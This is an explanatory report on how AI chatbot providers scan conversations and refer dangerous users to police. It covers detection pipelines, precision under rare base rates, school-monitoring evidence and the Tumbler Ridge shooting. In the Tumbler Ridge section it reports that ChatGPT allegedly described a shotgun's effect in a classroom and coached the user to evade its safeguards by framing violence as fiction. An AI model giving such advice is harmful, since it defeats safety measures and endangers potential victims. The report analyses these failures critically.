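# Relying on AI Providers to Detect and Report Dangerous Users to Authorities

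## What it means for an AI company to report a user

In a proactive referral, the company that runs an AI chatbot as a service (the provider) reports a user to the police or another state authority without being asked. The provider scans conversations for signs of violence or other serious crime, has staff read the alarming ones, and passes a small number on. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. OpenAI published the figure but did not name the countries or agencies involved or say how many referrals led to an arrest.

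*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from six US AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft state that they may report users to the authorities on their own initiative. Google and xAI claim only a general right to disclose user information for purposes such as safety, and do not name who would receive it.

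Cheon and colleagues define the practice by three features: the company acts without a request, the information comes from a private conversation between a user and an AI, and the recipient is a state authority. Their definition leaves out public posts and tips from other users because, unlike a chatbot conversation, a public post has an audience and a tip comes from someone who complained.

### Requests, statutory reports and alerts

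In a proactive referral, the suspicion starts inside the company. When police bring a warrant, or make an emergency request for data without court papers because a life may be at stake, they already suspect someone and the provider responds. The two are easy to confuse because the US emergency disclosure rule covers both emergencies that police bring to a provider and those the provider finds itself. The rule lets a provider give user data to government when it believes in good faith that someone may die or be seriously hurt.

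OpenAI's published counts show that it now refers users to authorities more often than governments send it emergency requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for January to June 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other account data. In the following three months, the company made over 200 referrals of its own. OpenAI also turns down most emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data in one. Police who claim an emergency have to convince the provider, while the provider can report a user on its own judgment.

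Providers have no choice about reporting child sexual abuse material. A US statute requires any provider that knows of such material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The duty applies even when no danger is imminent, but it does not require providers to search for the material. NCMEC staff act as an intermediary between the company and the state, reviewing the reports and sending them on to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026. At quarterly rates, that is roughly 300 for every proactive referral. The ratio overstates the difference in the number of users reported, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image.

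Some warnings go to a parent or a chosen contact instead of the state. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, lets an adult name someone for the company to notify if the user seems in serious danger of self-harm. ChatGPT tells the user that a notification may follow, a trained reviewer checks the case, and the message to the contact leaves out what the user wrote. Meta alerts parents when a teenager talks to its AI about self-harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Such an alert mainly leads to care, as Cheon and colleagues put it, while a referral to the authorities can become an investigative lead or evidence in court.

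### One case, from conversation to court

Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. In an invented example, Marek has lost a warehouse job and blames the shift manager.

Over three weeks, a man tells a chatbot how his manager humiliated him. He asks how to appeal a dismissal and, later, what time the loading dock empties. One night he writes that he has bought a gun and that she will not see the end of the month. At this stage, the provider stores his messages on its servers and uses them to generate replies. Some of the information is about the manager, who may never have used the service and has not agreed to anything.

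In the next step, detection, the provider's software examines what users write and do. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The software flags Marek's conversation as possibly showing danger or a breach of the rules. Nobody outside the company has the text yet, and perhaps no one inside has read it, but the provider now processes Marek's words to judge him as well as to answer him.

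In human review, trained staff then look at the flagged message, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time, since the software may pick up a signal without identifying what the user meant. Marek's reviewer could dismiss the flagged message as a bad joke or close the account. Most cases that lead to any action end with the account closure and involve only the company and the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lists milder steps, such as a warning or a limit on use. OpenAI investigates the more serious cases further and rates the level of risk by what it calls structured criteria. The provider contacts the authorities only if the case meets its referral threshold, the standard it has set for doing so. OpenAI's threshold is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

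If Marek's case meets the standard for reporting, the provider sends the police some or all of the conversation, along with account information to help find him. None of the six companies says that it tells users about a referral, even after the danger has passed. The agency that receives the information may also pass it on to others. In one Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI gave information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

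The provider doesn't control what happens next. Officers may visit Marek, warn the manager, search for the gun or arrest him. Prosecutors may later use his messages as evidence in court. The provider passed on the conversation to prevent a killing, but the state may now use it to punish him. Cheon and colleagues insist that using it for punishment needs its own justification. They compare every stage with the original conversation, not just with the stage before, because a series of small, reasonable steps can lead to something said in confidence being used in a very different context.

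### Kinds of danger

Marek's case involves violence against another person, which is the main focus of proactive referral and the subject of OpenAI's threshold. Identifying this kind of danger also requires the most interpretation, because people write thrillers, rage about their bosses and ask about massacres in the news, and their words can look much like a plan.

Self-harm raises a different problem, since suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions and a police visit can make matters worse. OpenAI announced in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement," citing users' privacy. Cheon and colleagues recommend that all AI companies keep self-harm cases separate from police referrals. They cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians for fear of coercive intervention. The other five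 companies' documents do not rule out sending conversations about self-harm to the police.

Child sexual abuse material is itself illegal, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the user will do next. Software can also recognize a known image by its fingerprint. Much of the detection is therefore more mechanical than in Marek's case, though OpenAI also reports child endangerment, which can require more judgment.

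Requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are rarer and potentially far worse. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, singles out these two as the forms of misuse that could do catastrophic damage. Such requests may not meet a threshold based on imminent violence, because someone who asks for help altering a virus may be many months from being able to hurt anyone and may have no particular victim in mind. Closing the account does little, because the user can move to another company's model. De Mello Barreto therefore argues for a central reporting system that would warn other developers, which would make a report useful even when the police have nobody to arrest yet.

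### What a provider can see

Providers can detect and report dangerous users because most commercial chatbots handle what users type as unencrypted text. A company that runs an encrypted messaging app cannot read the messages it carries between people, but a chatbot company's own model has to process the user's words in order to reply. Providers then keep a record of the conversation, partly because features such as memory and personalization depend on it. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that the choices that make a chatbot useful also leave a searchable record for others to obtain.

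Providers cannot see every conversation, and the gaps in what they see are growing. When a person runs a model on their own computer, no provider receives the text. Some companies are working on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a mode in WhatsApp that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Christakis calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise." The mode protects what users confide from police, litigants and thieves, but if Marek had used it, Meta would have had no readable conversation to flag.

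Someone carefully planning violence who knows that a provider scans conversations can switch to a tool that nobody scans. Proactive referral probably works best on people who do not know about it, or who are too distressed or impulsive to care. A fall in flagged conversations could mean either that fewer people are planning violence or that more of them have switched to unscanned tools.

### The case for reliance and the case against

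Someone who plans violence alone may tell nobody except a chatbot. The police have no reason to seek a warrant, and family and friends may notice nothing. The provider may be the only one who knows of the plan in time to stop it, and closing the account only keeps the provider from seeing more. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack.

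OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," but the only support it has published is links to two news stories. One concerns the Brazilian case, in which the authorities accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child. Outsiders cannot tell from two stories what the other 200 or so referrals achieved.

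The case against reporting users begins with privacy. Christakis writes that hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots as though the exchange were private, in a tone they once kept for a doctor or a diary. To find one user like Marek, a provider has to use software to scan everyone else's conversations too. Some of the people it flags will be novelists or people letting off steam, and a mistake can bring armed officers to their door. Even when the provider interprets the words correctly, police may arrest someone who had prepared nothing. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home over an alleged threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office after Anthropic reported a conversation with its chatbot Claude.

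Fear of a referral may also silence people who would otherwise ask for help, including those whom a chatbot might have talked down. Direct evidence for this is lacking. Cheon and colleagues draw what they acknowledge is an analogy to studies of government surveillance, which found, for example, that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden exposed the scale of US monitoring in 2013. The analogy is reasonable, though someone who stops talking about a violent impulse loses more than someone who avoids an encyclopedia article.

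The other half of the objection is that the provider writes the criteria, applies them and chooses what to hand over, and no judge looks at the case beforehand. In June 2026, Christakis found that the practice's criteria, volumes and error rates were almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since published one quarterly total, which does not show how often the company was wrong.

Both cases can be right about the facts, because a provider may be the only witness to a murder plot and also a poor judge of which plots are real. How far anyone should rely on providers depends on three issues. The first is detection, meaning how many dangerous users the software and reviewers find and how many harmless ones they flag by mistake. The second is overreach, meaning whether reporting stays limited to the imminent killings its defenders cite to justify it, and how it harms the people it affects.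 The third is legal exposure, since the law has to settle when a provider may report, whether the police may use what they receive, and who is liable when a report is false or never made.

The last question is who outside the company can check any of this. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful enough to share.

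## Finding dangerous users among ordinary ones

A provider with hundreds of millions of users cannot pay people to read every conversation, so software scans them first. At Anthropic, that software is largely Claude. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company instructs or retrains versions of the model as classifiers, each for one kind of harm, and runs several at once during the user's conversation. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models work with, without using too much computing power or penalizing too many harmless users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement. OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to the company's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

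A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the cutoff score for flagging a conversation. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous people but also flags more harmless users, such as novelists. OpenAI has not published the cutoffs it uses for violence, but after the Tumbler Ridge killings, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, promised the Canadian government that the company would periodically reassess them.

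Single messages often reveal little. If a user asks what time the loading dock empties, the question looks sinister only to someone who has also read his three weeks of complaints about his manager. OpenAI therefore trains ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several. Anthropic uses software to summarize individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries together, which can expose an account whose interactions look harmful only when taken together. Anthropic describes this technique as a tool against cyber misuse and similar abuse, and does not mention using it to find people who threaten violence.

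Flagged conversations then go to human reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI described a small team that reviews users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban them. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but the company decided during human review not to tell the police.

Cheon and colleagues found that only OpenAI states in its policies that a person decides whether to make a referral. Meta and Google mention human reviewers, but neither connects them with reports to the authorities. Anthropic doesn't promise human review before a referral in its policies either, though its staff read the Florida woman's messages before the company reported her.

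### What providers publish about their mistakes

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their monitoring at some length in these documents from 2025 and 2026, but neither company discloses what share of its flags for violence are false alarms or what share of dangerous users it misses.

Anthropic's count of overturned bans is the closest thing to an error figure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of the appeals. A year earlier, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000, or 3% (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The higher reversal rate could mean that the company now bans more people by mistake, or that it has become more willing to admit mistakes. The figures also cover bans for every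 reason, including using Claude from an unsupported country, and wrongly banned users may have left without appealing.

Missed cases are even harder to count. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the software's verdicts, to look for risks it had missed. The researchers then applied the "rule of three", under which reviewers who find no missed case among *n* conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.5% for 600 conversations.

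A limit of 0.5% is useful for suicidal thoughts, which are fairly common among people who use a mental-health chatbot, but useless for murder plots, which are much rarer. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10 million contains a missed plot, reviewers would have to read 30 million conversations and find no missed plots. In practice, a provider mostly learns about a missed plot when someone carries it out.

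### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Even excellent software will mostly flag harmless people if the danger is rare enough. The calculation needs three numbers:

- The base rate, π, is the share of all users who are in fact dangerous.
- The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of dangerous users whom the software flags.
- The false-positive rate, *q*, is the share of harmless users whom it flags by mistake.

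Among *N* users, the software correctly flags *s*π*N* people and wrongly flags *q*(1 − π)*N*. Precision is the share of correct flags among all flags, and *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The other numbers in this example are assumptions. If one user in 10 million were planning an attack, that would be 120 people. Software that flagged 90% of them and only 0.1% of harmless users would be performing very well. It would flag 108 of the 120 attackers and 1.2 million harmless users, so about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

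If human reviewers then kept 95% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones, about 103 attackers would remain among 12,000 harmless users. If the provider reported everyone left, the police would receive nearly 120 names for each real attacker.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the formula to show how far this falls short. The likelihood ratio, *s*/*q*, is how many times more likely the software is to flag a dangerous person than a harmless one. For at least half of all flags to be correct, this ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π. Pollanen applies this to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent felony before trial. About 3% of defendants do, so a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be correct. Existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

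The imaginary chatbot software has a ratio of 900, and the reviewers raise it 95-fold, to 85,500. That is thousands of times higher than the ratio of any of the court tools. But with a base rate of one in 10 million, the provider would need a ratio of about 10 million.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Attackers left after review | Harmless users left after review | Precision |
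|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 103 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Software flags every attacker | 114 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Software flags half as many attackers (45%) | 51 | 12,000 | 0.4% |
| Ten times as many attackers (1 in 1 million) | 1,026 | 12,000 | 7.9% |
| Software flags a tenth as many harmless users (0.01%) | 103 | 1,200 | 7.9% |
| Reviewers keep a tenth as many false cases (0.1%) | 103 | 1,200 | 7.9% |
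| Software and reviewers both make a tenth as many false-positive errors | 103 | 120 | 46% |

Precision depends mostly on the base rate and the two false-positive rates. Improving the sensitivity barely changes it, because 90% is already close to the maximum. Sensitivity still matters because every attacker the software misses may go on to kill someone.

Raising the cutoff for flagging users reduces false positives but also misses more attackers. Suppose the provider raises it until the software flags only 45% of attackers and 0.001% of harmless users. After review, 51 attackers and 120 harmless people would be reported, so about 30% of the reports would be correct. But 69 of the 120 attackers would go unreported. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores, a common fix for a disappointing tool, doesn't help. The tool has to get better at telling attackers from harmless users, which requires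 better evidence or better interpretation of it.

OpenAI's real system cannot closely resemble the example. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million weekly flags would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers, but OpenAI describes a small team. It also made only a little over 200 referrals in a quarter. Either its software wrongly flags far fewer than 1 in 1,000 users, or its cutoffs are so strict that it misses many dangerous people, and the published figures don't show which.

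Nobody knows the true base rate either, and it depends on what the provider counts as dangerous. For mass shootings alone, one in 10 million is probably too high. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson et al., 2021) counts 101 perpetrators in the United States from 1999 to 2019, or about five a year in a country of roughly 300 million people. The rate is much higher if the provider also counts people who plan to kill a partner or a rival. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which addresses the same problem in defenses against deepfake scams, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its examples, precision changes more than tenfold when only the base rate changes. The paper also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, where real attacks make up a larger share of what the software checks.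 A chatbot provider could similarly send reviewers only those conversations that combine a grievance, a named person and a weapon, but it would miss people who don't mention all three.

Even with low precision, the practice may be worthwhile, depending on what happens to the people flagged. Calling 120 people to find one killer might be worth doing if the call is friendly and the killer listens, but sending armed officers to 120 homes would be harder to justify.

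### What happened when schools scanned pupils' writing

There are almost no public measurements of how well software finds violence in chatbot conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a small one, which compares a language model's labels for messages in real chat logs with those of human readers. For messages in which the chatbot facilitated violence, the model found all three that the humans had marked and added seven that they had not, for a precision of 30%. The comparison covered only 20 messages, all written by the chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how well software finds dangerous users.

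Schools offer much more evidence. Thousands of US school districts pay for software that scans what pupils write on school accounts, using a process similar to a chatbot provider's. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how the process works at Gaggle, one of the largest companies. An algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. When danger seems imminent, Gaggle calls school officials directly, and occasionally calls the police if nobody answers. At the time, its software covered about 6 million pupils.

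The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the monitoring software Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and over 200 of those false alarms came from homework. The software also flagged a photography class for nudity that wasn't there, and a student editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health."

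So roughly a third of the alerts were useful, even though Gaggle says its staff check flagged material before alerting a school. That rate is an optimistic benchmark for a chatbot provider looking for killers, because the useful alerts included every kind of trouble Gaggle looks for, and unhappy teenagers are far more common than people planning murder. District officials did say the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is a real benefit if they are right.

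In Vancouver, Washington, the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Between October 2023 and October 2024, it flagged about 2,200 students, a tenth of the district's students, including about one in four at the district's arts school. One flagged student was a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

The arts school may illustrate another of Pollanen's results. If harmless members of one group display more of the warning signs than harmless members of another, a tool that counts those signs will be less precise for the first group, even when both groups contain the same share of dangerous people. Pollanen had in mind heavily policed neighborhoods, where people accumulate arrest records without being more violent. Horror writers and people with a dark sense of humor could similarly display more warning signs in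 their chatbot conversations without being more dangerous.

People who use school software rate it far more highly than the Lawrence records suggest they should. In Education Week's *Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, a survey report on Gaggle's website, Gaggle's users put false alarms at 15% of alerts. Users of such platforms also said their systems virtually never miss a dangerous situation, which they have no good way of knowing. They credited the software with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district the size of Vancouver's, that would be about 110 suicides, many times more than anyone would expect there without the software. An AI provider that judges its referrals by the impressions of the people involved could easily overrate them in the same way.

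Other evidence points to many false alarms. Prince and a co-author at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against such monitoring, studied tens of thousands of results from GoGuardian, a competing product that checks the websites pupils visit, and concluded that its false positives heavily outweighed its correct flags. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 school-monitoring companies. Ten said they use AI to flag pupils, but only six said they have people review the flags. Research on whether the products work was scarce, and Bryan and Lurye likewise found no independent study showing that monitoring reduces suicide or violence.

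Outsiders had to fight for the numbers even in a public school system. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reports that the district broke the state's open-records law in dealing with students who were suing over its Gaggle software. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product. AI companies are private, so no open-records law lets reporters obtain their alerts.

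Chatbot providers may well do better than Gaggle did. A 2026 language model can usually tell an essay about suicide prevention from a suicide note, and it can read the whole conversation. But a school counselor can talk to the pupil in person. A reviewer at an AI company has only the text and the account data, and may not know whether the user is writing a novel or planning a shooting.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

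The 90% sensitivity in the example depends on attackers writing something worth flagging. Researchers who study threats use the term "leakage" for telling a third party about an intention to harm someone. Peterson and colleagues examined diaries, court files, news reports and other public records on 170 people who committed mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46%) had leaked their intentions. Only 35, about a fifth of all the shooters, had specifically threatened a shooting. The other 44 who leaked had talked about violence in more general terms.

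Earlier studies, with smaller samples and different definitions, mostly found higher rates, between 58% and 87%. Young attackers leak most often. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 12 of 13 school shooters and 18 of 21 shooters aged 20 or under had told someone. Shooters who had been in counseling or were suicidal beforehand were also more likely to leak, so the researchers interpreted leakage as a cry for help. If they're right, some of the people who confess a plan to a chatbot may be hoping someone will stop them.

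Most of the leaks happened face to face. Only ten of the 170 shooters leaked online, although many of the attacks predate social media and all of them predate ChatGPT. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for chatbots, and they could be higher or lower. Some people will tell a chatbot things they would never tell a colleague. Others will use one to plan an attack and reveal their intentions through their questions without meaning to.

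A leak can also come too late for a reviewer to act on it. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the massacre in Pittsburgh, found that the gunman's only clear leak was a post on the social network Gab about a minute before he went in. He had posted less and less in the preceding week.

People who kill their partners follow a much less regular pattern. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, found 39 publications that report how often the killer had announced the killing through words or armed threats. The reported rates ranged from 16% to 97%, and the announcements came between one day and two years before the death. A provider that sees such a threat cannot tell from the words alone whether a killing might follow the next day or two years later.

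All these studies start with people who killed and look back at how many had made threats. A provider needs to know what share of people who make threats will kill. That share is bound to be much smaller, because enormous numbers of people say they could murder their boss without meaning it.

### Biological and cyber misuse

The search for biological or cyber misuse starts from a smaller group, because few people ask for help altering a virus or breaking into a company's network, while almost everyone gets angry. De Mello Barreto suggests that any mandatory scanning should be limited to predefined signs of these two kinds of misuse. This would protect privacy, since the software would skip nearly everything people confide. It would also raise the share of reviewed conversations that involve real misuse.

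These projects also take time, which gives a provider more evidence. Someone developing malware or planning laboratory work may exchange thousands of messages with a model over several weeks. Investigators can review the whole account, compare it with related accounts, and check their findings against outside sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July 2026. A hacked network leaves traces that other people can find, so a suspicion of hacking is easier to confirm than one based only on a man writing that he hates his manager.

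Dangerous users are harder to identify in biology because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic could not determine the work's purpose from the science alone. It investigated further, partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute, and eventually banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. Anthropic describes the people in all five of its biological cases as working scientists and withheld their names because it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

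A false positive is therefore hard even to define here. If a scientist with a legitimate job does dangerous research in a country that Anthropic does not serve, the company may be right to ban the account whatever the scientist intended, but it is much less clear whether it should also report the scientist as a threat.

Open statements of intent are also less useful than they are with violence. Anthropic observes that users who announce a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated, since capable people know to hide it. A narrow list of indicators can also miss people who hide their purpose. One Russian buyer in the 2026 report used Claude to obtain goods for military customers, and each request, for a price quote or a list of suppliers, looked like ordinary office work. A list broad enough to catch that buyer would also catch many honest purchasing managers.

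The threat reports show that providers can find serious misuse, sometimes before anyone else does, but they don't show how often providers fail. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it does not disclose how many investigations produced no results or how many harmless researchers its classifiers blocked.

### What providers never see

Even a perfect classifier only works on conversations it can read. A banned user may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it learned of the shooter's second account only after police released the shooter's name. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service the researchers were using returned within days.

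Other people move to a competitor, whose reviewers do not know their history, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which ran on local models. Providers also cannot see encrypted chats, and when they do not retain conversations, reviewers have no history to consult if a later message looks alarming.

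These gaps lower the real sensitivity. Suppose, in the example, that half of the 120 attackers reveal something in their conversations, close to the share of mass shooters who leaked, and that the provider can read 80% of what those people write in time to act. It could then find at most 48 attackers. The same software and reviewers as before would pick out 41 of them, along with the same 12,000 harmless users. Flawless software and reviewers would clear all 12,000 and find seven more attackers, but would still miss the other 72.

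## Deciding which cases go to the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's detection worked for at least the account it flagged and banned in June 2025. OpenAI did not refer the account to police because it judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for referral.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, had written extensively to ChatGPT about gun violence scenarios. According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

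Staff may have disagreed about what that threshold meant. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a lawsuit in which a victim's family alleges that about a dozen employees saw an imminent threat and recommended alerting the Canadian police. If the allegation is true, the result depended as much on who made the final decision as on how the rule was worded.

Van Rootselaar also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users did not detect. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed six more people, five of them students, before killing herself (*The chatbot murder guide*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*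 (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. According to the province, OpenAI employees met British Columbia officials the next day without mentioning the banned account, and a day later asked for help reaching the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal revealed the staff debate. The province's account comes from The Post Millennial, a partisan site, which took it from The Globe and Mail.

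On February 26, O’Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, who had summoned OpenAI to a meeting that week. She said the company had since loosened its criteria and would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which OpenAI seems to have lacked when it needed one. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. DW quotes Altman as saying he was "deeply sorry" and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, as calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

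In September, Mother Jones published what it described as details of the conversations. ChatGPT reportedly gave a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice as "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." Mother Jones did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

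If these exchanges came from the first account, OpenAI's reviewers could have read them in June 2025, and the conclusion that there was no credible planning is much harder to defend. If they came from the second, the company never reviewed them, and part of the failure was in detection after all.

The public may soon be able to read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. A US federal judge has ordered OpenAI to release them in lawsuits over the shooting, with only narrow redactions, including any tactical advice. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date as December 8. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company went to court to contest a demand for documents from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

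### What a report could have changed

The police may already have known of Van Rootselaar, but the evidence is thin. Hot Air (2026), a partisan blog, quotes a statement that local officers knew of her before the shooting and had made a visit.

Earlier police contact could have made a report from OpenAI more useful. Officers who already had a file on a troubled teenager might have taken a warning about gun violence more seriously, gone back to the house and asked about guns. They might also have decided that they already knew what was in the report. The eight months between the ban and the attack left time for a visit to help, but also for its effect to wear off.

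The police might also have had little legal basis to do more than talk to her. OpenAI's leaders had found no credible plan. Some laws against threats apply only if the threat reaches another person, as Cheon and colleagues point out, and a chatbot may not count as one.

On October 14, 2026, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack. If the charge is correct and the two were already in touch in June 2025, an investigation might have found messages between them, which would have been far stronger evidence than her conversations with ChatGPT. But nothing made public so far establishes that they were in touch that early.

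A referral would probably have improved the chances of preventing the killings, though nobody can say by how much. But the right threshold for referrals also depends on how many harmless people wrote similar things to ChatGPT that summer.

### OpenAI's threshold before and after

OpenAI has hardly changed the main phrase in its threshold for referring cases to the police. In August 2025, the company wrote that it might refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, Newsday reported the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk" of such harm. In April 2026, OpenAI used almost the same words, but wrote that it notifies the police in such cases, rather than that it "may" do so.

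The larger change is in the evidence OpenAI needs for a referral. In June 2025, it looked for credible and imminent planning and did not find it. Under the newer criteria, it can refer a user who has not stated the target, means or timing of an attack, if reviewers infer that violence may be close. O'Leary's letter and the April post both describe this as a "potential risk" of imminent violence. Read literally, that would cover almost any angry person with access to a weapon. OpenAI presumably applies it more strictly, or it would make far more than about 200 referrals in a quarter.

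O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioral and police experts "several months ago," which may mean before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold could recheck the accounts it recently banned for violence against the new one. O'Leary does not mention such a check, which might have picked out Van Rootselaar's account while she was still alive.

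The case for dropping the requirement is that people planning an attack seldom set out all the details. More than half of the mass shooters in Peterson and colleagues' data who leaked their intentions did so only in general terms. A rule requiring a target, a weapon and a date would have missed all of them, and probably many of the others. A chatbot provider also has more information than most people who hear such remarks. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, quotes Marple, who used to work at OpenAI and Google, as saying that a chatbot exchange is in some ways easier to assess than a search query, because a conversation contains much more context than a cryptic search such as "how to bomb".

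But a target, a weapon and a date are also facts that a second reviewer can check and the police can act on. Without them, the reviewer has to judge what kind of person would write this way. Cheon and colleagues warn that OpenAI's change may extend referral from plans that users reveal in conversations to predictions of what users might do. Marple lists people who could be caught by mistake, including novelists, people acting out fantasies, and researchers who invent convincing threats to see how a chatbot handles them.

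Even a specific threat may not be serious. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over conversations that seemed to threaten its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights." He later told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him. Cases with no named target or weapon will be harder to judge than this one.

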